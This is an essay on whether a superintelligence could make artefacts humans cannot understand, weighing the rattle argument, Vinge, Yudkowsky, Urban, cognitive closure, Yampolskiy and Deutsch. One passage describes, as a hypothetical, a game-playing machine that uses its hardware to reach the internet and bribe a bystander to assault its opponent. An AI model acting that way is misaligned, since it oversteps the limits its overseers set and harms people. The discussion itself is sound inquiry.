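# Could a Superintelligence Make Things Humans Cannot Understand?

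## The argument from a baby's rattle

The argument from a baby's rattle is an informal argument that people could not understand what a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human, would make. A baby can play with a rattle without knowing how it works, while an adult can see most of how it works at a glance. According to the argument, adults would be in the baby's position next to a superintelligence. Philosophers have debated the same question more carefully, and mathematicians and game players now face a version of it when they study proofs and moves that machines produced.

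The rattle comes from Nimja's *Super Intelligent* (2017), a web essay of about a page. It was partly inspired by a 2015 Wait But Why article in which Tim Urban compared people facing a superintelligence with a chimpanzee facing a skyscraper. Nimja writes that a six-month-old gets a lot out of a rattle, which makes a noise, clunks against other things, has colour and tastes bad. But the child doesn't think about how the toy works or how anyone made it. An adult recognises that the rattle is plastic, probably non-toxic. The adult can tell from the seams that it has several parts and where it is likely to break, and can guess from the sound that there are hollow bits of plastic inside. They can also estimate its size, its centre of gravity and how it would feel in the hand. With some help from the internet, they could probably work out most of the production process and make a reasonable guess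 at the exact type of plastic.

One of these inferences depends on hearing, the last ones depend on the internet, and nearly all depend on the adult already knowing about plastic, so Nimja is not quite right to credit them all to sight alone. An equally clever adult from 1700 would learn much less from the seams.

Nimja then argues that a superintelligence would understand everything humanity has ever built more easily than an adult understands a rattle. Anything the superintelligence made, however, would be incomprehensible to people and would look to them like science fiction or magic. They could not imagine such a thing "even on an abstract level."

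### The steps of the argument

Nimja does not set the argument out in premises and leaves several of its steps unstated. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. A baby can enjoy a rattle but cannot grasp how it works, how people made it, or even that people made it.
2. An adult can work out most of this by inspecting the toy.
3. The adult's greater intelligence explains the difference. (Unstated.)
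4. A superintelligence would exceed adults by at least as much as adults exceed babies. (Unstated.)
5. So a superintelligence would understand everything humans have made, and more easily than an adult understands a rattle.
6. No mind can grasp the products of a mind that far above it. (Unstated.)
7. So humans could not understand anything that a superintelligence made.
8. Nobody can imagine, even in outline, a thing that they could not understand. (Unstated.)
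9. So humans cannot conceive of a superintelligence's products, even in the abstract.

Step 5 is the *understanding claim*, step 7 the *unintelligibility claim* and step 9 the *unimaginability claim*. Nimja presents them close together, but each can be true while the next is false.

The understanding claim involves two different abilities, understanding other people's work and making work that other people cannot understand. A master carpenter can tell at a glance how an apprentice built a stool, and the apprentice can still follow how the master built a better one. In the same way, a superintelligence might completely understand everything humans make and still make things that people could learn to understand. Only premise 6 rules this out, and its only support is the case of the baby.

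The unintelligibility claim, in turn, does not establish the unimaginability claim. People often have a fair idea of a thing even though they cannot understand how it works. A patient who knows nothing of the mechanism can imagine a pill that stops ageing, and can describe what it would do and how one might tell whether it worked. The unimaginability claim is also a little odd if taken literally, because "a product that no human could understand" already describes one in the abstract. A more sensible reading is that people could form no specific idea of what the products would be or do.

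Even on that reading, people may be able to understand a thing once it is explained, even if they could not have imagined it beforehand. In 1763 the English cleric Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark relieved fevers, after trying it on himself and then on about fifty other people. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) traces the history from Stone's powder to aspirin and the enzymes it acts on. Stone could not have imagined those enzymes, but medical students now routinely learn about them.

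Premises 3 and 4 are also open to doubt. The adult from 1700 is a problem for premise 3, because part of an adult's advantage over a baby is knowledge, which people can acquire. Premise 4 puts baby, adult and superintelligence on a single scale, which the writer Kevin Kelly, at The Technium, considers the most common misconception about artificial intelligence. People draw intelligence as a line rising from small animals to geniuses, like a sound level in decibels, and then easily extend it upwards. If intelligence is instead a bundle of different abilities, a machine could be far ahead of people in some and close to them in others, and "as much as adults exceed babies" has no clear meaning. A defender can restate the premise one ability at a time, but then has to show that the gap is large in the abilities that matter for understanding.

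### What counts as a superintelligence, and as an artefact

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used definition of superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether it runs on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. In many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The exclusion matters here because organisations already make airliners and computer chips that no one person fully understands, and the rattle argument is about more than the limits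 of one person's understanding.

The argument depends on a wide gap between a superintelligence and people, so it needs a definition close to Bostrom's, in which a superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some definitions are looser. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary of a bill by two US legislators, Sanders and Casar, applies the word to any AI system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition includes a system that only matched people, and the comparison with a baby would not apply to such a system.

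The things such a mind would make or inspect are artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose, and splits it into three conditions. The maker must produce the object on purpose, which excludes the shavings left over from carving wood. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick that someone throws for a dog. And the object must serve some further purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason. Philosophers have extended the idea to software, languages and musical performances, where it is less clear what the modified material would be. The rattle argument suits a broad sense of the word, in which an artefact is anything made on purpose, whether a toy, a program or a mathematical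 proof.

### Inventing, following, checking and using

Nimja uses the word "comprehensible" for what people would lose, but the word is too broad because it covers four abilities. People can *invent* a product, *follow* it (understand why it works once somebody has shown them), *check* that it works, and *use* it (benefit from it). The history of aspirin shows that people can have some of these abilities without the others.

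A person can use aspirin to treat a headache without knowing any chemistry. People used willow bark, which contains related substances, in much the same way for more than two thousand years. Hippocrates knew of it in the fourth century BC.

A chemist can understand how aspirin is made without knowing why it relieves pain. Felix Hoffmann of the German firm Bayer described the recipe in a US patent of 1900, reproduced in Google Patents' *Acetyl salicylic acid*. The chemist heats salicylic acid with acetic anhydride for about two hours at about 150 °C, cools the liquid until crystals form, and purifies them. A trained reader can see why this works: an acetyl group, a small cluster of atoms, moves from the anhydride to the salicylic acid. But in 1900 nobody knew why the product relieves pain. In 1971 John Vane and colleagues found that aspirin blocks enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins,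 substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Aspirin blocks these enzymes by attaching an acetyl group to them.

A laboratory can check aspirin without knowing any of this. Hoffmann's patent includes simple tests to identify it. Ferric chloride turns a solution of salicylic acid violet but not a solution of aspirin, and the aspirin crystals melt at about 135 °C. Checking whether the drug works requires testing it on patients. *The 125th Anniversary of Aspirin* (Werz, Stettler and colleagues, 2024), a review written partly by Bayer employees, describes a trial in which 392 adults with feverish respiratory infections received a single dose of aspirin, paracetamol or a placebo. Both drugs lowered the fever significantly more than the placebo did, and that result doesn't depend on anyone being able to explain it.

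It can also stand against expert opinion. In *The discovery of aspirin*, the historian of medicine Walter Sneader (2000) recounts that Heinrich Dreser, Bayer's head of pharmacology, vetoed clinical studies of the drug because he mistakenly believed it harmed the heart. Doctors now prescribe low doses of it to prevent heart attacks. Dreser's colleague Arthur Eichengrün took the drug himself, without ill effects, and gave a supply to another colleague, who recruited physicians to try it in secret. One dentist's patient reported almost immediately that a toothache had gone. This account is Eichengrün's own, written almost half a century later, but Sneader compared it with the surviving documents and found it credible.

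Even the inventor may not understand the invention. According to Eichengrün, Hoffmann made the compound on instruction, without knowing what it was for. Eichengrün knew that the aim was a medicine without the stomach irritation, nausea and ringing in the ears that the older salicylate drug caused, but he did not know how the medicine worked. DPMA's *Aspirin*, a history published by the German patent office, credits Hoffmann, Eichengrün, Dreser and the physician Kurt Witthauer with establishing the drug, but adds that they "never understood it correctly". The philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that something similar is true of everything people build. In his view, building takes "black boxes all the way down", because every maker relies on processes that the maker did not design and does not fully understand.

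The baby already uses the rattle, and in a small way checks it with every shake, but cannot follow how it works. So if the unintelligibility claim is true, people lose the ability to follow a superintelligence's products but might go on using and checking them, as they did with aspirin for some seventy years before Vane explained its action in 1971. The aspirin case differs in two important ways. People know how to measure a fever, but a superintelligence's product might have effects that nobody knows to look for. People also eventually learned how aspirin works, whereas the unintelligibility claim is that nobody could follow the products in question, however long they tried and whoever helped them.

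### How much is "anything"?

Nimja's conclusion begins with the word "Anything", so a single exception refutes it, and exceptions are easy to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, points out that a superintelligence could not beat a competent human at noughts and crosses. It could play perfectly, but people can too. If asked for a method for never losing, it could write a short list of rules that a ten-year-old could follow. A superintelligence does not have to use all of its ability in everything it makes, so it could also make a sandwich or a coat hook that people understand.

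Nimja presumably had grander products in mind, and there are weaker versions of the claim that allow for coat hooks:

- *Some* of a superintelligence's products would be beyond human understanding. One such product would make this true, and perhaps a sufficiently long calculation would do. Taken alone, it implies little about how people would live alongside such a mind.
- *Most* of them would be. This is hard to assess, because the answer depends on how one counts. A superintelligence that ran a factory might turn out a million ordinary bolts for every baffling machine.
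- *The ones that matter* would be: the medicines, weapons, scientific theories and plans on which people's lives or knowledge came to depend.

The last version is the most interesting, because noughts and crosses is not a counterexample to it and it would have practical consequences if true. It is also harder to support than the version about some products, since a defender has to show that the important products and the incomprehensible ones are largely the same.

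### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views on whether a superintelligence could make things humans cannot understand. Some hold that a sufficiently superior mind would use concepts that human brains cannot form, so no explanation would help. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, whatever kind of mind came up with it. A third view, between these two, is that the limits are length and effort. People could understand each step, but some products would take more steps than anyone has time to follow, and some may have no short explanation.

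Several questions divide these views, and most of them are at least partly open to evidence:

- Is a baby the right comparison for an adult facing a superintelligence? Babies grow up, and what they actually grasp is a matter for experiment.
- When machines analyse things that people have made, do they find more in them than the makers knew?
- Can mathematicians follow proofs that AI systems have written, or can they only check them?
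- Do experts learn anything they can put into words from game-playing programs that beat them, or from designs that no engineer would have drawn?
- Could a more capable mind explain its work to a less capable one, and would it have any reason to do so honestly?
- If people came to depend on products that nobody could follow, how much would that add to the risk of a catastrophe?

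## The case that a superior mind's products would be beyond us

Some writers think that people could never understand a superintelligence's more important products, no matter who explained them or for how long. Their three arguments are that a superintelligence would know facts people don't, that human brains have fixed limits on what they can think about, and that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and understandable. Some of these arguments show only that people could not have predicted or invented a product, which is a much weaker claim than that they could never understand it.

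### Vinge's wall across the future

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem in his fiction. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!" and thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a wiki about mathematics and AI, quotes Campbell's letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

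Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, turned this writer's difficulty into a general claim. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds would then speed up progress, partly by designing still better minds. Vinge compared this change to the rise of humans. Other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. He called the change the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world. Science fiction writers who took technology seriously had already noticed "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations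 ended in the unknowable within the near future.

Vinge did not think that speed was the main difference between a superior mind and a human one. He called a mind like a human's that only ran faster "weak superhumanity." To explain "strong superhumanity," which would differ in more than speed, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of the dog's thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight.

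Vinge did not keep strictly to "unknowable" even in 1993, and later softened the claim. In the same paper, he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. *Unpredictability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), quotes two people who thought that much more could be predicted. The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought that its creators' values would be a good guide to the world it made.

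Vinge's claim is about forecasting, so it better supports the idea that we couldn't imagine a superintelligence's products than the idea that we couldn't understand them. People can come to understand things that nobody could have forecast, as happened with aspirin.

### Predicting a better player

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more exact reason why a superior mind is hard to predict. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, can predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program necessarily gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

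Yampolskiy states the general version as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions precisely and consistently. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people might still predict many of the decisions, or do better than chance on all of them.

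People can also predict how something will end without being able to predict the steps along the way. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, and that he would guess the same next move for both. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win a game between them. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will end up there without being able to predict any of the turns.

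An imaginary program named RandomBlue, from an example on Arbital, shows how unusual this kind of knowledge is. Someone playing against Deep Blue gives each of its legal moves a probability before every turn, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses the move that it estimates gives it the best chance of winning, so if it makes a move the player thought unlikely, that move probably has an advantage the player missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

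Such predictions require some knowledge of the agent. The visitor knows that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. Arbital suggests that even people who did not know what a superintelligence wanted could work out something from what it built. Explorers who found a giant alien machine might guess that its pipes were made of metal to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables were there to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. The article rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. This is a difficulty for the unimaginability claim, because the article otherwise emphasises how hard such minds are to predict.

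The chess argument is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player could not *invent* the winning move, since predicting the move means coming up with it. That player may still see very well why the move wins once it is on the board.

### The air conditioner sketch

The explorers recognise superconducting cables only because they already know about superconductors. An agent might instead use facts that its observers have never heard of. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, though the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful.

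His example is an eleventh-century household that wants to keep cool. Its members could understand a plan to bring cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a solution at all. The compressor squeezes a vapour, which makes it hot. The vapour gives off this heat outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve to a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, becomes cold and absorbs heat from the room. To see this in the sketch, the household would have to know how pressure affects temperature, and that electricity can drive a motor. Being cleverer would not have told them this, at least not quickly, because people learned it through centuries of experiments.

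The example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it. If somebody ran it, the household would feel cold air within minutes. They could then use it and check that it worked, as people did with willow bark. If somebody explained it, they could probably learn to understand it too. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and the lessons, though long, could start with something as simple as a pump that warms up when someone works it. So the air conditioner illustrates a gap in knowledge between equally capable minds. It shows that people may be unable to invent a product or judge it from its design alone, but not that they would be unable to understand it.

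That is still a serious limitation when running something to see what it does would be dangerous, which is why Yudkowsky cares about it. His concept is also more precise than Nimja's "incomprehensible", because he specifies that observers who examine the machine before it runs can't tell that it will work.

How often people would be in the household's position depends on the subject. Yampolskiy quotes considerations on both sides from another Arbital article. One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly mapped, and the tricks that work on people have often been surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. But people understand some subjects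 well. Chemists know their reactions in such detail that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence against some surprises, such as faster-than-light travel, which would make it even harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

Noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly, is the clearest exception. But Yudkowsky adds that it is an exception only while the machine is confined to the game. A machine that could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player had options all along in the real world, which is much more complicated than noughts and crosses. Similarly, people could understand the superintelligence's coat hook completely and still have no idea why the superintelligence wanted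 one on that particular wall.

Treating bafflement as a sign of superior intelligence would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky points out that a program can surprise people while being less competent than they are, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind.

### Urban's staircase

Tim Urban goes further than Yudkowsky and denies that explanations would help. In the Wait But Why article that partly inspired Nimja, he separates the speed of a mind from its quality, much as Vinge did. He writes that chimpanzee brains lack the parts that let people use complex language, plan far ahead and reason abstractly. Even with its brain sped up thousands of times, a chimpanzee could not in ten years use special tools to assemble an intricate model that a person might finish in a few hours. It could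 get used to seeing a skyscraper without ever understanding that anyone had built it.

Urban then places the minds of different species on a staircase and imagines a machine two steps above humans. He calls this machine only slightly superintelligent, but says it would exceed people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees. People could not comprehend what it could do "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". A machine near the top would be as far above people as people are above ants, and could spend years trying and failing to teach people the simplest part of what it knew. A machine that kept improving itself would soon pass the top of the staircase. Urban concludes that there is "no way to know what ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do".

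This is the full unintelligibility claim, including the failed lessons that the air conditioner example leaves out. Urban's evidence for it is thin, however. He drew two steps up as the same distance as the gap between chimpanzees and people, but nobody has measured either. Kevin Kelly's complaint about single scales of intelligence applies here as much as it does to Nimja. Urban also treats some things about superintelligence as knowable. Later in the same article, he follows Bostrom in making a very broad prediction that it will probably lead either to human extinction or to a kind of immortality for the species. He was more careful in a later talk, which Knowledge at Wharton reported, and said only that people "might not even be able to understand what it did".

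Critics of the comparison reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, have language and can ask for an explanation. To answer them, Urban needs to explain why teaching a chimpanzee about skyscrapers fails and why people would face the same obstacle. Some philosophers had already worked on such an account.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand that property or theory. A property is no less real because a mind is closed to it. Part of the electromagnetic spectrum is invisible to people, but it existed before anyone built instruments to detect it. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, though they are made of electrons.

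McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed, because people can do it and armadillos can't. The rattle argument requires relative closure, because the superintelligence must understand what it has made.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar line in the 1970s between *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which will always elude them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the thesis that there are built-in constraints on the problems people can solve, and therefore on what they can know. The argument for such limits, and the further steps that lead from them to a superintelligence's products, go roughly as follows:

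1. The human mind depends on the brain, an organ that evolved as other organs did.
2. Whatever equips an organism to do some things also prevents it from doing others.
3. Other species lack concepts that no amount of training can give them.
4. So humans probably have limits of this kind too.
5. A superintelligence with a different structure could form some of the concepts that humans cannot.
6. Some of its important products would depend on those concepts.
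7. So humans could not follow those products, however well anyone explained them.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers the steps up to the fourth a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings, and he expects genes to limit mental abilities in the same way. Rats can't learn to run a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long they train, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky thinks people should be grateful for their limits, because a creature whose genes didn't constrain its growth would be a shapeless blob, and a mind without constraints would likewise have no abilities. Deutsch holds that human progress has no bounds. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still be limited, since English has infinitely many sentences but none of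 them are in Greek.

He also supports the fifth step, suggesting that some differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people can't solve them. The difference in structure matters because McGinn thinks a large increase in general intelligence would not help anyone answer his main example of closure, the question of how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, people's descendants would remain stumped "no matter how large the frontal lobes" became, as long as they formed concepts the way people do now. So closure depends on what kind of mind one has. The rattle argument is about degrees of intelligence, so it has to assume separately that a superintelligence would also be a different kind of mind, which may well be true of a machine.

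Consciousness shows what a real case of closure might look like. McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but not with how these depend on the brain. When they look at a brain, they see only things laid out in space, such as cells and signals, which don't seem able to explain an experience. Inferring the causes of what they observe doesn't help, because purely physical causes are enough to explain physical observations. Still, McGinn supposes that the correct theory exists and is no more miraculous than the theory of how the liver makes bile. If he is right, a superintelligence that had the theory might use it to build a device that gives its wearer any experience they choose. People could use the device and easily check that it worked, but they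 would never know why it did.

People might at least know that there was something to explain. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, but it could notice the events that atoms explain, and if it was curious it would be permanently puzzled by them. People with this kind of closure are better off than Urban's chimpanzee, which doesn't realise that the skyscraper needs an explanation.

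The best defense of the strong view combines the air conditioner argument with the argument from closure. The eleventh-century household could not understand the sketch because it lacked facts, which a teacher could have supplied. But if some of the facts that a superintelligence discovered required concepts that no human could form, a sketch based on them would stay meaningless to us even after lessons and after we had seen the machine run.

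The combined argument has weak points, though. Humans may well have limits, but the fourth step doesn't show where they are, and thinkers have misplaced them before. John Locke believed that a true science of matter was beyond human reach, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks mistaken. The third step draws on animals that have no writing or mathematics, so it may not tell us much about a species that has both. People can also sometimes make up for an ability they lack. Chomsky mentions that humans cannot navigate as ants and bees do, but can sometimes match them by using instruments.

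The sixth step is the least secure. Neither McGinn nor Chomsky argues that concepts closed to humans would matter for medicine, engineering or strategy. McGinn treats consciousness as unusually mysterious. He puts it at a different level from quantum theory and cosmology, and suggests that the harder parts of those subjects may be just within human reach. Most of what people would want from a superintelligence involves matter and energy, and human concepts have worked well for those subjects so far.

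Chomsky's main historical example also suggests that people can understand a product even when something behind it remains a mystery. Seventeenth-century scientists thought they understood a thing only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, an idea Newton himself found absurd. According to Chomsky, nobody ever made gravity intelligible in the old sense. Scientists instead settled for theories they could understand and gave up on making the world itself intelligible. But an engineer who can work out from Newton's law why a satellite stays in orbit understands the satellite in any ordinary sense. If the mysteries behind a superintelligence's products were like gravity, people could accept them as laws and still understand the products.

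Closure even casts some doubt on Nimja's other main claim, that a superintelligence would understand everything humans have made. McGinn holds that a mind can form the concept of an experience only if it can have experiences of that kind. A person born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. By this standard, a machine that had never tasted or heard anything would miss part of what a cook or a composer was doing, however thoroughly it analysed their work.

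### Decisions that nobody could explain

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to show, without relying on biology, that there are limits. He presents two results as complementary. *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

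He introduces unexplainability with the example of a system that approves or rejects mortgage applications. It feeds a hundred facts about each applicant into a neural network, a program that combines its inputs using a large number of learned weights. A list of all the facts and weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Naming only the one or two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the others also contributed, and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

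Yampolskiy generalises by treating an explanation as a form of compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole system while keeping everything relevant to the decision, just as a losslessly compressed file is shorter than the original. One can encode any decision, together with the data and program behind it, as a number, but no method can shorten every number without loss. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 2^(N−1)), so at least two of the long strings would have to share a short version. Hence some decisions have no shorter accurate account. Yampolskiy says that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then not always make the best ones.

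The theorem is correct, and it applies to nearly all strings. Any one method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten digits or more. But nearly all strings are random jumbles, unlike most things people care about. Ordinary software compresses English text a great deal because English is full of patterns, and a trained network also gets its abilities from patterns in its data. Yampolskiy's argument shows that incompressible decisions are possible in principle, but not that a superintelligence's important decisions would be among them.

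An explanation of one decision also needs to cover much less than the whole system. If the mortgage network rejects every applicant who has no income, whatever the other ninety-nine facts are, then "You have no income" is a complete and accurate explanation of such a rejection. Yampolskiy is right that when a decision depends on a hundred small influences, a short explanation will leave some of them out. But that is a conflict between accuracy and brevity. The full explanation might be tedious without any single part being too hard for anyone to understand.

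The result is also difficult to apply to artefacts, because Yampolskiy is concerned with how a system arrived at its decision, whereas understanding a product means knowing why it works. He observes that people are black boxes too. They can't explain how they recognise faces, and experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated suggest that people often make up reasons for what they have already done. Yet we can still understand the bridges people design. In his own chess example, a program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. The explanation is accurate, and a good player can follow it without knowing anything about the program. This is hard to reconcile with his later statement that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

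### Explanations that nobody could understand

Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility on the idea that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex, so some will be too long for a person to check or too complex to understand. Putting the explanation into simple words doesn't help. One could in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, and people could read every line of it without understanding the whole.

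Yampolskiy then argues that understanding something requires a certain level of ability. Students who plan to study mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, while those who plan to study history average 148. When adults explain difficult things to small children, they simplify heavily or make something up, such as the stork that brings babies. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult would be at least as wide as the gap between adults and small children. He predicts that humans will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and suspects that the practical limit is much lower.

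These comparisons are weaker than they look. The GRE averages reflect who applies to study each subject, so they don't show what historians could learn if they had to. An IQ score compares a person with other people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 would be so rare that we should not expect anyone who has ever lived to have it. That rarity follows from how the scale works and doesn't establish that any concept requires such a score. Children who are told about the stork usually learn the truth within a few years.

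Yampolskiy's other argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statements about the whole numbers have no proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with true statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He grants that the matching might not preserve what the decisions mean, and offers it only as a way to show that explanation is sometimes impossible.

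But Gödel's theorem applies to superior minds as well as to humans. If a statement can't be proved from certain axioms, a superintelligence using those axioms can't prove it either. It could add new axioms, but so could people. When a program has reached a decision, the record of its steps proves that it did so. There might be no proof that the decision was the best one available, but then the superintelligence would be guessing too.

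Yampolskiy's best argument, and the last to consider, is about size. He compares human minds with simple machines that have too little memory to recognise certain patterns that more powerful machines can. A person can keep about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a superintelligence that keeps a trillion. He then concedes that the comparison holds only in practice, writing that people and superintelligent machines are not in the same class "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". If so, there are probably explanations that no human could get through in a lifetime, and some decisions are likely to be incomprehensible in that sense. But this would be a limit on time and memory, which people already extend with paper, computers and colleagues, rather than on the concepts they can form.

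## The case that people can understand whatever can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the comparison between people and chimpanzees. He thinks that a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that any mind that can create them could, in principle, understand whatever any other mind can explain. He calls such minds *universal explainers* and thinks people are among them. If he is right, a superintelligence might think faster than people and remember more, but people could, in principle, understand any idea it had. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from economics, the history of technology and the philosophy of science.

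### What Deutsch means by an explanation

Deutsch takes his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this account, people form theories by guessing at explanations for what puzzles them and then criticising the guesses, partly by testing them, rather than by deriving theories from observations. Deutsch told the writer Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016) that testable predictions are only a tiny part of a typical theory's content, and that the rest is about what exists and why it behaves as it does.

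In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. A Greek myth explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone spent part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could swap Demeter for another god, or grief for anger, and the story would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere gets less direct sunlight for half the year. This explanation is much harder to vary, and it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. In these terms, understanding an artefact means having a good explanation of why it works.

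Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that even copying another person requires guesses of this kind. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess that the aim is to make a fire, and what each action contributes. Merely adjusting one's confidence in existing ideas could narrow down such guesses but could never produce a new one. Deutsch infers that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising.

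That alone doesn't show that people could understand a superintelligence, because two minds could use the same method and still differ in which concepts they could form. Deutsch also has to claim that a mind able to create explanations at all can create any explanation.

### Why explaining would be all or nothing

Written numbers show how a small change can turn a limited system into an unlimited one. Roman numerals run out of symbols as numbers grow, so a scribe has to invent more or write ever longer strings of the largest one. With ten digits and a rule that a digit's position sets its value, a scribe can write any whole number. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, on the blog Fallible Pieces, quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

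Deutsch therefore has to say that animals don't create explanations even in a small way. In the interview *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested a counterexample. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door climbs onto a counter and jumps onto the door handle. It seems to have formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings. Such programs also let a wolf chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen, and another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. A dog caught in a bush shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment to escape. Only people can tell a campfire story, even though a wolf can carry out a hunt more complicated than any such story.

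This gives Deutsch a way to tell creativity from instinct, but it is hard to apply. He can attribute any clever animal behavior to an inherited program, and nobody can yet read such programs to check.

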